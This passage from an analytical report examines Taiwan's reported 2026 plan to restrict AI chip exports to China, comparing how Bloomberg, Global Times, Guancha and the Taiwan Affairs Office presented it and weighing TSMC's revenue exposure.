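In 2025 Malaysia agreed to match the American controls on AI chips fully as part of its own reciprocal trade agreement. Hawkins and Wu reported that by June 2026 it was unclear whether Malaysia had done anything to carry this out, and its trade minister had cast doubt on the status of the whole agreement. Singapore, under similar American pressure, had shown no interest in new controls. It was using its existing laws to prosecute several people for allegedly deceiving server suppliers about where the hardware would end up, much as Taiwan was using its forgery law. Taiwan would go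 further than either country if it made AI chip smuggling a crime.

### The ministry's reply and the new entity list

Taiwan's trade agency had not answered Bloomberg's questions when the story first appeared. By 20:20 that day, CNA had published a response from the Ministry of Economic Affairs (MOEA). The ministry said it would keep strengthening its management of strategic high-tech commodities, in line with international trends and to protect national security. According to the English version in The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026), it also said that Taiwan and the United States were holding talks on issues including "the inclusion of advanced chips under regulatory control".

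The ministry thus confirmed that it was talking to Washington about controls on advanced chips, but not that they would apply to every Chinese customer or that violators could go to prison. 自由時報 also reported the ministry as saying that the starting date was still under discussion. That suggests the ministry already expected some new rule to take effect.

The ministry preferred the term "illegal transshipment", which means sending goods through another country to a buyer barred from receiving them. It used the same language two days later, when deputy minister Ho Chin-tsang told reporters that Taiwan would keep discussing the problem with Washington, CNA reported. This wording was safer because it presented smugglers, rather than China, as the policy's target.

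On the evening of 9 June the ministry also published an updated entity list. The trade agency removed 13 entities and added 265 that it linked to weapons proliferation, in countries including China, Russia, Iran, Mexico, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. TechNews, a Taiwanese technology site, reported the list and the ministry's reply to Bloomberg together and presented them as signs of Taiwan's determination to meet international standards.

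The update did not carry out any of the plan Bloomberg had reported. It added 265 buyers to the existing system and left sales to unlisted Chinese companies unchanged. The trade agency could hardly have chosen 265 names in the few hours after the news story, so it had probably prepared the update already, though the ministry may have welcomed the chance to publish both on the same evening.

Kung Ming-hsin, the minister, went further on 17 June, the day the Taiwan Affairs Office responded. Legislators had called for tighter controls because of the suspicions about Supermicro. Kung said his ministry had begun amending the relevant laws and would act as quickly as possible, CNA reported. But he also said the government could not settle the matter until the national security authorities, the science council and the finance ministry had discussed it.

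### Share prices

TSMC's shares fell in US premarket trading on 9 June, according to a Liberty Times (自由時報) headline. In Taipei the next morning, Gigabyte and Asustek, which build servers with Nvidia chips, fell by as much as 3.2 and 4.4 per cent respectively. The Straits Times reported that both did worse than the wider market. These figures are the lows of early trading, so they are weak evidence of any lasting effect.

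Server makers had more reason to worry than TSMC did. TrendForce notes that American rules already barred TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. Those rules did much less to stop finished servers from reaching China through resellers. Under a Taiwanese criminal law, prosecutors in Taiwan could question a server maker about where its products had gone. Gigabyte and Asustek would probably have to check their customers more carefully, although the authorities had not accused any company of wrongdoing.

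### Relations between Washington and Beijing

The report appeared at an uncertain moment in US-China relations. Trump and Xi Jinping had recently met, and Trump had invited Xi to visit the United States, but the friendlier tone had not led to looser technology controls.

The 31 May guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls. It applied to any company headquartered in China, according to Financial News' *U.S. Department of Commerce Moves to Block Circumvention Exports* (2026). TrendForce's *U.S. Moves to Block AI Chip Exports to Overseas Chinese Units* (2026), citing Reuters, said that the subsidiaries might previously have been able to buy chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the generation that includes the B300.

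BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed on 17 June that the guidance applied to the controlled chips and to other advanced computing products containing them, such as servers. A Taiwanese company selling B300 servers to a Chinese firm's data centre in Malaysia therefore needed an American licence. The control Bloomberg described was for customers in China, so it might not have covered that sale. Taiwan's rules could have remained narrower than the American ones even after the reported change.

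The US Defense Department had also updated its list of "Chinese military companies", which Congress requires under section 1260H of a defence law. TechNews reported that the new list had 80 parent companies and 188 Chinese entities. On 9 June the Taiwanese site Newtalk reported in a headline that the list included leading AI and biotechnology firms and that one of them, WuXi AppTec, had strongly objected. A listing mainly limits a company's business with the Defense Department and does not ban exports to the company.

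Taiwan's plan followed two new American measures against Chinese companies within ten days, which may help explain why mainland commentators treated it as part of an American campaign. Taiwan was openly negotiating the controls with American officials and could hardly present them as a purely domestic decision, though the timing does not show that Washington ordered the plan.

### The case for acting despite Chinese pressure

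Some people in Taiwan thought the government should go ahead even if Beijing retaliated. On 12 June TechNews published a commentary whose headline said that possible Chinese economic coercion no longer affected the government's decisions on chip exports to China. The commentary argued that if the United States was tightening its controls even while trying to improve relations with Beijing after the Trump–Xi meeting, Taiwan had little to gain by waiting for the pressure to ease.

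The Control Yuan had made a related argument in its 2025 investigation of four Taiwanese technology companies suspected of helping China build chip production lines. It wrote that much of Taiwan's chip technology originally came from the United States, which could retaliate if it believed Taiwan was helping China's technology advance. On this view, not acting also carried a risk, which Taiwan had to weigh against possible punishment from Beijing.

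Taiwan had good reason to fear the United States more than China over chips. American penalties could seriously damage TSMC, while China's export ban of July 2025 had done little harm to its targets. But those targets were mostly defence companies, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen if Beijing targeted farmers or manufacturers who depend on mainland customers.

TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Reportedly Weighs Tighter Curbs on China-Bound Chips* (2026), a programme from 11 June featuring Domingo Yang of the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a Taiwanese think tank, raised the more optimistic possibility that stricter rules could bring Taiwan new business. Foreign customers and governments might, for instance, prefer suppliers whose servers were unlikely to end up in China. The programme also reported that demand for AI had just given TSMC its highest monthly revenue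 ever. With such strong sales, the industry could probably afford to lose some Chinese buyers, but this would not protect other Taiwanese exporters if Beijing retaliated against them instead.

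## 10 June 2026: Global Times and other mainland media respond

The Taiwan Affairs Office (TAO) did not comment on Taiwan's plan until 17 June, so for a week the mainland's response came mostly from journalists and the experts they quoted. Two articles published on 10 June, one in Global Times and the other apparently from the nationalist website Guancha, called the plan a "certificate of loyalty" to the United States. Both relied on a Bloomberg report from the day before. Global Times left out everything the report said about smuggling, and the Guancha article credited Bloomberg with a prediction it had not made.

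### The Global Times article

The Global Times article was in English, so foreign readers were more likely to see it. Global Times published it online at 18:08 on 10 June, though some accounts date it to 11 June. The article quoted an interview from "Wednesday", which was the 10th. There does not seem to have been a second article the next day.

Global Times began with a short, accurate summary of Bloomberg's report. It wrote that Taiwan was considering much stricter export controls, covering all customers on the mainland, as part of its trade talks with Washington. Much further down, it added that the controls would probably apply to chips above a certain processing power, and that Taiwan had not fully decided how closely to follow American policy.

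Global Times slightly changed a quotation from Hawkins and Wu, who had written that Taiwan "has agreed to directionally follow the US approach". It replaced "Taiwan" with "Taiwan regional authorities", in keeping with Beijing's vocabulary, and changed "has" to "have" inside the quotation marks to match. It also credited the information to "sources", although Bloomberg's information came from one person.

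The criticism started in the second paragraph, before any explanation of how the controls would work. An unnamed mainland expert said the plan would be another case of the DPP authorities serving as a "pawn of the US" and currying favour with Washington. The expert said that using the chip industry as a "certificate of loyalty" risked turning Taiwan from a "high-tech island" into a "hollowed-out island".

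Hardly any of this was new. TAO spokespeople had used nearly the same phrases about TSMC's American factories in January. Global Times gave no reason for withholding the expert's name, though the expert revealed nothing confidential and only repeated officials' public statements. Bloomberg's sources, by contrast, had an obvious reason to stay anonymous because they were describing confidential negotiations.

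The January phrases did not fit the June plan very well, because they were about factories moving abroad, not sales to the mainland. Near the end of the article, Global Times tried to connect the two by citing "mainland observers", also unnamed. They said Washington ultimately wanted to drain the island's chip industry completely, and that "kneeling to the US" would therefore destroy it. They compared the plan to the January investment memorandum, which they called an unequal deal. For Chinese readers, the word "unequal" recalls the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century. The comparison makes both policies look like concessions to Washington, but it does not explain how export controls would drain the industry.

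Global Times also reported that TSMC had earned 7 per cent of its first-quarter revenue from mainland clients, "according to media reports". That figure covers all of TSMC's mainland business. American rules already barred the company from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so the plan threatened much less than 7 per cent of its revenue. Readers could easily mistake the figure for the amount TSMC might lose, because Global Times placed it directly after a warning that the plan could hurt Taiwanese companies.

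The next two paragraphs covered the Huawei listing of June 2025 and the mainland's ban that July on exports to eight Taiwanese organisations. Global Times did not claim that the listing had caused the ban, but it gave no other reason, and many readers would have assumed the ban was retaliation. The article ended with the Foreign Ministry's remark about DPP subservience, the only official comment on Taiwan's chip policy that it included. The remark was a year old and concerned the Huawei listing.

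### Li Yong's two claims

Li Yong, an executive council member of the China Society for WTO Studies, was the only critic Global Times named. He said the DPP authorities were disregarding the interests of the island's companies and residents to please the United States. He argued that no export ban would suppress the mainland's high-tech industries, and that this one would have "catastrophic consequences" for Taiwan's chip industry and gradually hollow out its core competitiveness.

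Li Yong's two claims can both be true. If mainland companies can replace Taiwanese products fairly easily, a ban will hurt Taiwanese sellers more than mainland buyers. But the damage to those sellers would depend on how much of the products concerned Taiwan lawfully sells to the mainland, and he gave no figure.

If mainland chips are good enough to replace the ones Taiwan stops selling, as he argues, Taiwanese companies will probably lose many of their mainland customers eventually, even without a ban. A ban could speed up the loss, but it would be only part of the cause.

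In the remarks that Global Times printed, Li Yong did not accuse Taiwan of breaking World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. This is a little surprising, because he is from a society that studies the WTO, and both Taiwan and the mainland are WTO members. But a legal complaint might have been awkward, because the mainland had itself cut off exports to Taiwanese organisations in July 2025.

### The facts that Global Times left out

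Global Times did not mention that the plan was meant to deal with smuggling, that American rules already banned the sales in question unless Washington approved them, or that Taiwan was considering criminal penalties.

Global Times reporters almost certainly saw these points. Hawkins and Wu's opening sentence described stricter controls "to further align with US measures" and then called them "an effort to address semiconductor smuggling". Global Times copied the sentence almost word for word up to "US measures" and left out the rest. Hawkins and Wu explained the American ban in their second paragraph and Taiwan's lack of one in their third.

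The article did not mention that the plan was meant to stop smuggling, so the only reason it offered for the plan was American approval. This omission matters most for the phrase "certificate of loyalty", which is a claim about Taiwan's motive. Taiwan had its own reasons to act against smugglers, who had allegedly lied to its customs officers and used its ports. Readers who know this can still conclude that Taiwan mainly wanted to please Washington, but they have another explanation to consider.

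Global Times left out the American ban, which made Taiwan's plan look as if it would stop a lot of lawful trade. Its readers could not tell that those most at risk from the plan were already selling without an American licence.

The existing ban is consistent with the charge that Taiwan was serving Washington, and could even support it, because Taiwanese courts would be punishing people for sales that the United States had chosen to restrict. Three weeks later, *台当局要配合美国对大陆实施芯片禁运？* (2026), from the Fujian news site 台海网, made this argument, citing the Hong Kong agency China Review News. The agency explained that such sales broke American rules but carried no matching penalty in Taiwan. It argued that Taiwan volunteering to help enforce a ban was quite different from Washington imposing one.

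Mainland media were therefore free to mention the existing ban, and critics could acknowledge it and still make a reasonable case against the plan. It is unclear why Global Times did not mention the ban. Its reporters may have wanted a short article, although they included the investment memorandum and three events from 2025.

They also did not cite the statement in which Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs confirmed the talks with Washington. The Straits Times had published it in English six hours before the Global Times article appeared. It would have helped their case, because Global Times could have quoted the Taiwanese government as well as Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

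### The "harsh criticism" from Taiwanese media

Global Times reported that the plan had "drawn harsh criticism from some Taiwan-based media outlets" and quoted two of them. The United Daily News, a newspaper generally sympathetic to the opposition Kuomintang, had quoted industry insiders as saying that the ban was "bound to increase corporate compliance costs", a fairly ordinary complaint about regulation.

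The other outlet was cnyes, a financial news site. According to Global Times, cnyes said Taiwan was central to the world's AI supply chain, was home to TSMC and other chipmakers, and had many companies that assembled Nvidia chips into servers for large data centres. It added that further restrictions on the mainland market "could impact the business of these related companies".

This passage closely resembles one in Bloomberg's report, in which Hawkins and Wu wrote that new restrictions "may impact" Taiwan's industry, then mentioned the island's dominance in AI chips and its many firms that assembled Nvidia processors into data-centre servers. The points are nearly the same, so cnyes was probably summarising Bloomberg. If so, Global Times took a cautious sentence by two reporters for an American news agency, repeated on a Taiwanese website, and presented it as harsh Taiwanese criticism. It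 gave no headline or link for either Taiwanese article, which made the context hard for readers to check.

Global Times mentioned only the complaints, but two Taiwanese outlets gave smuggling as the reason for the plan. 自由時報, which usually favours the DPP, reported early on 10 June that the government wanted to stop chips being smuggled to China. TechNews gave the same reason and warned that Beijing might condemn the plan. Both were news reports, so they don't show that Taiwanese journalists supported it.

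### The Guancha article

Ruan Jiaqi's Chinese-language article, *向美递投名状！*, is best known from a copy on the Chinese-Canadian website 华侨网. The byline there is only "this paper", and the website does not mention Guancha. Ruan writes regularly for Guancha, so the article very likely first appeared there. The website warns that it has not verified the text, and the original wording may have been slightly different.

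Ruan's tone was harsher than that of Global Times. The headline said that Taiwan was handing the United States a certificate of loyalty, and the first sentence called the DPP authorities willing American henchmen (*zhǎoyá*, 爪牙, literally "claws and teeth"). The headline also said, in quotation marks, that Taiwan was "plotting" to extend its chip restrictions to all mainland companies. Bloomberg had said "considering". Chinese writers commonly use Ruan's verb, *yùmóu* (预谋), for planning a crime.

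But Ruan kept much more of Bloomberg's report, including some facts that weakened the article's own case.

| Reported by Hawkins and Wu | Global Times | Ruan |
|---|---|---|
| The controls would cover all mainland customers | Yes | Yes |
| They were part of trade talks with Washington | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan had not decided how far to go | Yes | Yes |
| The purpose was to deal with smuggling | No | Partly |
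| The United States already restricted such sales | No | Yes |
| Smuggling AI chips to China would become a crime | No | Yes |
| Taiwan had detained suspected smugglers in May | No | No |
| The American rules were meant to deny China a military advantage | No | No |
| Malaysia and Singapore had not gone as far | No | Yes |

The "partly" is there because Ruan changed the wording. Hawkins and Wu wrote that Taiwan wanted more legal tools against the "diversion" of advanced hardware to China. Ruan wrote that it wanted to use more legal means to obstruct the "flow" of that hardware into the mainland. "Diversion" implies that the goods are going where they should not, while "flow" could describe ordinary trade. Ruan mentioned smuggling later, but as something Taiwan would make a crime, not as the problem that had led to the plan.

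Ruan made a similar change to Bloomberg's description of the plan. Bloomberg had said it would be among the "most far-reaching" steps Lai's administration had taken to protect Taiwan's technological and national security interests. Ruan wrote that "American media" thought it would be among the most radical (最激进) steps taken "in the name of" protecting Taiwan's technological security. Bloomberg had not suggested that security was a pretext. Ruan also dropped the word "national", which might imply that Taiwan is a nation.

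Ruan wrote that TSMC's shares fell by as much as 4.96 per cent on Tuesday after the news but closed up 0.26 per cent. TechNews reported the same figures and specified that they were for TSMC's American depositary receipts, which represent its shares and trade in the United States. Ruan did not mention the receipts, so most readers would probably have thought the figures were for the shares in Taipei. Ruan did report the recovery, which TechNews left out of its headline. The recovery suggests that investors soon decided the plan was not a serious threat to TSMC, or that the fall also had other causes.

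Ruan also cites an unnamed Taiwanese outlet as saying that any further limits on the mainland market "will" hit Taiwanese companies and severely damage their central position in the AI supply chain. This looks like the cnyes passage that Global Times quoted, with some changes. In the Global Times version, further limits "could" affect the companies, and Taiwan's industry was described as central to the supply chain, with no suggestion that it was about to lose that position.

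### Malaysia, Singapore and the claim about isolation

Ruan followed Bloomberg in comparing Taiwan with Malaysia and Singapore, but removed some of Bloomberg's uncertainty. Hawkins and Wu had written that it was unclear whether Malaysia had taken any steps to match the American controls, while Ruan wrote that Malaysia had not issued any detailed rules. Hawkins and Wu had also described American worries that Nvidia chips were reaching China through Malaysia, which Ruan called groundless accusations.

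Ruan correctly reported that Singapore's government was relying on existing laws and reminding businesses to follow American rules. Ruan did not mention Singapore's prosecutions, so readers would have thought Singapore differed from Taiwan more than it did.

Hawkins and Wu introduced this comparison by saying that if Taiwan made AI chip smuggling a crime, it "would stand apart" in a region where governments also had to manage their relations with China. They meant that Taiwan would have a stricter law than its neighbours. They did not say that anyone would stop buying Taiwanese chips or working with Taiwanese companies. The Taipei Times printed a version of Bloomberg's report that ends before this remark.

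Ruan turned this into a prediction, saying Bloomberg had "mentioned" that if the Taiwan authorities insisted on catering to the United States in this way, the island's semiconductor industry would "fall into isolation" (陷入孤立) in the Asia-Pacific.

That is a much stronger claim. A government can have an unusual law without its companies losing customers or partners, and most of Taiwan's advanced chips go to buyers outside China who would not need to worry about it. Isolation might follow if China retaliated and other countries then kept their distance from Taiwan, but neither Bloomberg nor Ruan made that argument.

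A week later, a reporter repeated the claim in a question at the TAO's briefing. The state agency China News Service printed the question in *台当局拟严管AI芯片输入大陆 国台办回应* (2026). The reporter summarised Bloomberg's news about criminal penalties, then said that "opinion on the island" regarded the plan as Lai's "certificate of loyalty" to the United States and believed that Taiwan's semiconductor industry would "fall into isolation" if he insisted on it.

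The question and Ruan's sentence share an unusual amount of wording. Both contain "insist on this" (执意如此), "will cause" (将导致), a reference to the semiconductor industry and "fall into isolation", in that order. The reporter dropped "in the Asia-Pacific", which made the isolation sound more complete. The other half of the supposed opinion on the island, the certificate of loyalty, was in Ruan's headline.

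In Ruan's article, the first half of this "opinion on the island" was a mainland journalist's own view, and the second half was a mistaken paraphrase of an American news agency. Ruan attributed neither to anyone in Taiwan. Some Taiwanese critics may well have said similar things that week, since people there had argued for months about whether the government was giving Washington too much, but China News Service named neither these critics nor the reporter. The similar wording suggests that the reporter used Ruan's article or a text based on it, though both could have drawn on another source.

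Attributing the claim to Taiwanese opinion made it more useful to Beijing, because a prediction that Taiwan will suffer is harder to dismiss as hostile when it seems to come from Taiwanese people worried about their own jobs than when it comes from a mainland journalist. But the TAO's spokesman, Chen Binhua, mentioned neither isolation nor a certificate of loyalty in his reply, and Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026) left out the supposed island opinion.

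### How closely the coverage matched Beijing's position

Beijing had not stated a position on the plan when the two articles appeared, so they are better read as a forecast of what officials might say. Parts of the forecast were accurate. Li Yong's two claims were close to what Chen said on 17 June, when, according to Xinhua, he talked about the mainland's progress in chips and AI and warned that Taiwan would lose its core industrial advantages faster. Both men were repeating an argument Zhu Fenglian had used after the Huawei listing, so Li Yong did not need inside knowledge to make it.

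The media's more colourful language predicted Chen's answer less well. He did not mention the pawn, the kneeling or the hollowed-out island, although the TAO had used all three images in January. He also accused the DPP authorities of abusing judicial measures to disrupt cross-strait supply chains. This was an objection to the criminal penalties, which readers of Global Times alone would not have known about.

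Neither article was good evidence that Beijing would retaliate, though some readers may have taken parts of them as threats. Global Times mentioned the export ban of July 2025, which was old news by then. Ruan cited Taiwanese media as the source of the warning that the plan could bring countermeasures. Hawkins and Wu had also predicted that Beijing would respond, before any mainland outlet had written about the plan.

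## 17 June 2026: the Taiwan Affairs Office gives the official position

Chen Binhua, a spokesman for the Taiwan Affairs Office (TAO), gave Beijing's first official response to the chip plan at a regular briefing on the morning of 17 June, eight days after Bloomberg's report. He criticized Taiwan's government very harshly but did not threaten a penalty, and he finished by inviting Taiwanese companies to the mainland. Xinhua's English report that evening was much milder than his remarks.

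### The question and the answer

A reporter told Chen that, according to Bloomberg, the DPP authorities were considering strict controls on AI chip sales to the mainland and wanted to make unauthorised exports a crime. The reporter also cited supposed opinion on the island about a certificate of loyalty and isolation, then asked for a comment. Neither the reporter nor Chen mentioned the smuggling that Taiwan wanted to stop or the American rules that already restricted these sales.

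*台当局考虑对向大陆销售AI芯片实施严厉管制？国台办回应* (2026), from Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of Global Times, presents the exchange as a transcript. Its wording matches the China News Service version.

Chen said that "if the report is true" (如果报道属实), the plan would "further confirm" an accusation Beijing already made about the DPP's character. In his second sentence he dropped the condition and criticised "the practice" of abusing the judiciary to break supply chains, as though Taiwan were already doing it.

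Chen described the DPP's motive as *yi Mei mou du* (倚美谋独), "relying on the United States to seek independence". According to this argument, Taiwan restricts chip sales to please Washington, Washington supports Taiwan in return, and the DPP uses that support to move towards independence. Taiwan was discussing the controls in trade talks with American officials, which is some evidence for the first step, but Chen gave none for the last. Taiwan also had more ordinary reasons to cooperate, including lower American tariffs.

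Chen mentioned the United States only in the slogan. In January the TAO had also accused Washington of coercion, but this time Chen blamed only the DPP.

Chen was presumably referring to the proposed criminal penalties when he spoke of "abusing the judiciary" (滥用司法). He did not explain why prosecuting people for unlicensed exports would be an abuse. Taiwan could already imprison people for unlicensed sales of some chipmaking machines to the mainland, so the plan would have extended an existing penalty to more products.

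Chen also said that the practice went against the economic laws of the market. Every export control does this to some extent, including China's own. On 9 June the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian had defended China's ban on exporting dual-use goods to the Japanese military, saying it was meant to contain Japan's remilitarisation. Beijing therefore accepts security as a reason to restrict trade. The disagreement is over whether Taiwan has such a reason, which Chen did not discuss.

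He then predicted, without giving figures, that the controls would limit the Taiwanese chip industry's room to grow and cause Taiwan to lose its core industrial advantages "faster" (加快), a word that implies the loss has already started. He compared Taiwan to someone who lifts a stone only to drop it on his own foot, a proverb Chinese officials often use about their opponents.

Chen spent more than half of his answer on the mainland's own technology rather than Taiwan's plan. He said that the mainland kept making breakthroughs in chips and AI, that its large AI models led the world's open-source community, and that its brain–computer interfaces had moved from laboratory theory to early clinical use. He did not name any specific chip or chipmaker.

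The claim about open-source models was reasonable, since the best downloadable AI models are Chinese. But developers can train such models on Nvidia hardware, so a good model does not show that the mainland can do without chips made in Taiwan, and brain–computer interfaces are even less relevant.

The list makes more sense as a sales pitch. Chen said this progress was creating more room for the two sides to combine their strengths, and he welcomed Taiwanese companies to the mainland, where they could "embrace the certainty of development". This slightly weakens his prediction that Taiwan would be the one to suffer, because if the two sides' industries really do complement each other, cutting the trade between them would also do the mainland some harm.

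### The Chinese and English versions

The harshest phrase in Chen's answer was *sangxin bingkuang* (丧心病狂), which he applied to the DPP's efforts to separate the two economies. It describes a person who has lost all reason or conscience, and Chinese speakers also use it for atrocious crimes. It roughly means "frenzied", but Xinhua translated it as "recklessly", a milder word that politicians use about many ordinary policies.

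| Chen's Chinese, translated fairly literally | Xinhua's English |
|---|---|
| "If the report is true" | "If the reports were true" |
| Frenzied in promoting "decoupling and breaking chains" | "Recklessly pushing for economic decoupling" |
| Relying on the United States to seek independence | Seeking US support for a "secessionist agenda" |
| The practice of abusing the judiciary | "Attempting to abuse judicial measures" |
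| Lifting a stone only to drop it on one's own foot | No proverb; the moves would damage Taiwan's own chip sector |
| Breakthroughs in chips and AI, with open-source models and brain–computer interfaces as examples | Breakthroughs in "chip manufacturing, AI and other advanced technologies" |

Xinhua's word "attempting" was fairer to Taiwan than Chen's wording, because nobody had yet been prosecuted under the plan. But "chip manufacturing" was a bolder claim than "chips", because the mainland has had the most trouble catching up in manufacturing, as the TSMC silicon in Huawei's AI chip had shown.

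The Taiwanese news site ETtoday published *傳我擬嚴管AI晶片輸陸 國台辦：推動「脫鉤斷鏈」已喪心病狂* (2026) at 10:57 that morning, about nine hours before Xinhua's English report. ETtoday's headline used *sangxin bingkuang* without the "if", though the text kept the condition. Citing Bloomberg, the article also explained that Taiwan wanted more legal tools against the diversion of Nvidia servers to the mainland. Huanqiu and China News Service reported the insult but not the reason for the plan, and Xinhua's English report included neither.

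Other foreign audiences received the milder text. CGTN (2026) also used "recklessly". People's Daily's *Le PDP de Taiwan fustigé pour son plan de restriction des exportations* (2026), a French version of the Xinhua report, uses "irresponsablement" (irresponsibly), and the newspaper's Arabic edition uses a word close to "recklessly". The French headline refers to the DPP's "plan" as if Taiwan had already adopted it, while the Arabic headline mentions only reports of a plan.

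Xinhua may have softened Chen's language on purpose, or its translators may have followed their usual style. China Daily toned down a TAO statement in much the same way in January. Foreign readers who rely on these translations will think the TAO is more polite than it is, but in this case they would not have missed a threat, because the original Chinese didn't contain one.

### An answer without a threat

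Chen announced no countermeasure and set no deadline. He did not even demand that Taiwan drop the plan.

Chen did make threats that morning about another subject, an online platform that Taiwan's security agency had just set up for people on the mainland to send it political, military and economic information. Li (2026) reported in *Mainland slams DPP's intel platform, vows countermeasures* that Chen promised "resolute countermeasures" and said people who committed crimes by supplying information would face prosecution.

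The TAO had also gone further after the Huawei listing in June 2025. Zhu Fenglian used the words "despicable" and "disgraceful", which were about as harsh as Chen's language, but she also promised measures to protect normal trade. Global Times reported that promise in its opening sentence. Two weeks later the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) listed eight Taiwanese organisations, though it gave a different reason. Chen made no promise like Zhu's in June 2026, even though the new plan would affect many more mainland buyers than the Huawei listing had.

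The Foreign Ministry also said less than in 2025. The transcripts of its press conferences on 9, 10, 11 and 17 June, each titled *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference* (2026), contain no question or comment about the plan. This is weak evidence of restraint, because no reporter asked about the plan, and in 2025 the ministry had commented on the Huawei listing only after a Bloomberg reporter raised it. On 9 June, a South Korean reporter asked Lin about a meeting where South Korean lawmakers and Taiwan's deputy foreign minister had discussed chips and AI. Lin objected to the official contact but did not comment on the chips.

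MOFCOM does not seem to have commented on Taiwan's plan in June either. Its spokesperson He Yongqian discussed chip controls on 4 June, five days before the Bloomberg report, but she was addressing the new American guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. She said the United States had abused export controls and seriously undermined the stability of chip supply chains, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026).

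### Possible reasons for the restraint

The simplest explanation is that Taiwan had not yet imposed the ban. Chen's "if" supports this, and so does the contrast with the intelligence platform, which Taiwan had announced publicly. The Huawei listing was also already official when Zhu promised measures against it. Beijing would have looked foolish if it had punished Taiwan for a plan that Taiwan then dropped.

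This explains the lack of a penalty better than the lack of a warning. A government that wants to prevent a decision has most reason to make threats before it is final, and Taiwan was still negotiating. Chen could have said that Beijing would respond if the controls took effect. Perhaps he did not expect a threat to work, because the export ban of July 2025 had achieved so little.

Beijing might also have wanted to protect its improving relations with Washington after the recent Trump-Xi meeting. The American side had shown signs of restraint. On 17 June an AFP reporter asked Lin about reports that the US Commerce Department had held off adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and a major chipmaker to its own Entity List to avoid raising tensions. Chen's decision to blame only the DPP also fits this explanation.

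But other Chinese officials were openly criticising American chip policy that month. Lin answered the AFP question by telling the United States to stop "weaponizing trade and tech issues". On 9 June he had said that China would do what was necessary to protect companies, such as Alibaba and BYD, that Washington accused of helping China's military. The year before, a truce between China and Washington had not protected Taiwan from MOFCOM's listing, which came only two months later, in July 2025.

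Beijing was still putting pressure on Taiwan in other ways. In *China Taiwan Update June 26 2026* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, describes Chinese law enforcement and research voyages in the waters east of Taiwan and judges that Beijing probably aimed to erode Taiwan's sovereignty. If Beijing was holding back to protect its relations with Washington, it was doing so only on some issues.

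The answer may have been aimed partly at Taiwanese businesses, which Beijing was courting at the time. Chen's invitation came a few days after the Straits Forum, an annual gathering in Xiamen that promotes ties with Taiwan, where a vice chairman of the Kuomintang spoke on 13 June. A week after the briefing, Chen promoted "ten policy measures" for cross-strait exchange, including a trial of individual travel to Taiwan for residents of Shanghai and Fujian, according to a translation by the China newsletter Sinocism. A threat to Taiwanese exporters would have made this campaign harder.

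The TAO often invites Taiwanese companies to the mainland, though, so the invitation by itself is not strong evidence. Beijing could also have threatened defence firms again and left commercial companies alone.

The best supported of these explanations is that the plan was uncertain, and the appeal to business fits well with it. The evidence for the American explanation is weaker. Under any of these explanations, Beijing could still impose a penalty later, and Chen did not rule one out.

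He had not given up the media's stronger slogans either. On 8 July, after Taiwan approved another US$20 billion for TSMC's American subsidiary, he called the company's investment in the United States a certificate of loyalty, as 三立新聞網's *台積電增資美國廠200億美元 中國國台辦氣炸：「倚美謀獨」的投名狀* (2026) reported.

### Taipei's response

Taiwan's government does not seem to have replied to Chen directly. ETtoday's report of the briefing includes no response from the Ministry of Economic Affairs or the Mainland Affairs Council (MAC), which handles Taiwan's policy towards China.

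Taiwanese officials had already responded to the Bloomberg story on 11 June. Lee Hui-chih, spokesperson for Taiwan's cabinet, repeated the economics ministry's position on strengthening existing controls, according to Washinmura's *Taiwan to Tighten Chip Exports to China* (2026), which summarises a CNA report. Kung Ming-hsin spoke about amending the law on the same day as Chen's remarks, but he was responding to Taiwanese legislators.

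The MAC was willing to argue with Beijing that summer. Focus Taiwan's *KMT official's 'shared heritage' pitch at China forum draws MAC rebuke* (2026) reported that it criticised the Kuomintang vice chairman's speech in Xiamen for echoing Beijing's narrative. In July the TAO accused the head of the de facto American embassy in Taipei of behaving like an overlord. The MAC's spokesman, Liang Wen-chieh, responded the next day that relations with the United States were stable, according to 三立新聞網's *中國國台辦批谷立言是「太上皇」 梁文傑重申：台美關係穩定持久* (2026).

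Taiwan's government may have had little to gain from answering Chen about the chips. Officials were still working out the controls with Washington, and publicly defending criminal penalties would have confirmed a part of the plan that the ministry had so far avoided discussing.

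## The economic claims on both sides and the evidence

In June 2026, mainland critics claimed that the proposed ban would be catastrophic for Taiwan's chip industry, that export bans could not hold back the mainland, and that the DPP's deference to Washington was hollowing out the island. TSMC's figures for 2026 make a catastrophe look very unlikely. The mainland has kept advancing under American controls, but its AI companies are still short of advanced chips. TSMC's American factories lend some support to the hollowing-out charge, but export controls lend it very little.

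### What TSMC earns from the mainland

Mainland customers provided 8 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 9 per cent in the fourth, according to the company's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). The 7 per cent that Global Times gave for the first quarter of 2026 is in line with these figures. TSMC's figures are among the more reliable in this dispute, because a listed company that misreports its revenue can face lawsuits and fines.

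TSMC (2026) reported revenue of US$33.73 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025 and US$35.90 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Mainland customers accounted for about 9 per cent of the first figure, or about US$3.0 billion, and 7 per cent of the second, or about US$2.5 billion.

If TSMC lost all of these customers for the whole of 2026, its revenue would still grow by 34 per cent. TSMC (2026) told investors in January that its 2025 revenue was US$122 billion. By October it expected 2026 revenue to be about 44 per cent higher, or about US$176 billion, according to *台积电法说会*, a report for the mainland financial site Wallstreetcn (张, 2026). Without the mainland's 7 per cent, 2026 revenue would be about US$163 billion.

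A ban on AI chips would cost TSMC far less than that. TSMC already cannot make advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so the 7 per cent must come mostly from chips for phones, cars and other products, which the reported plan would not restrict.

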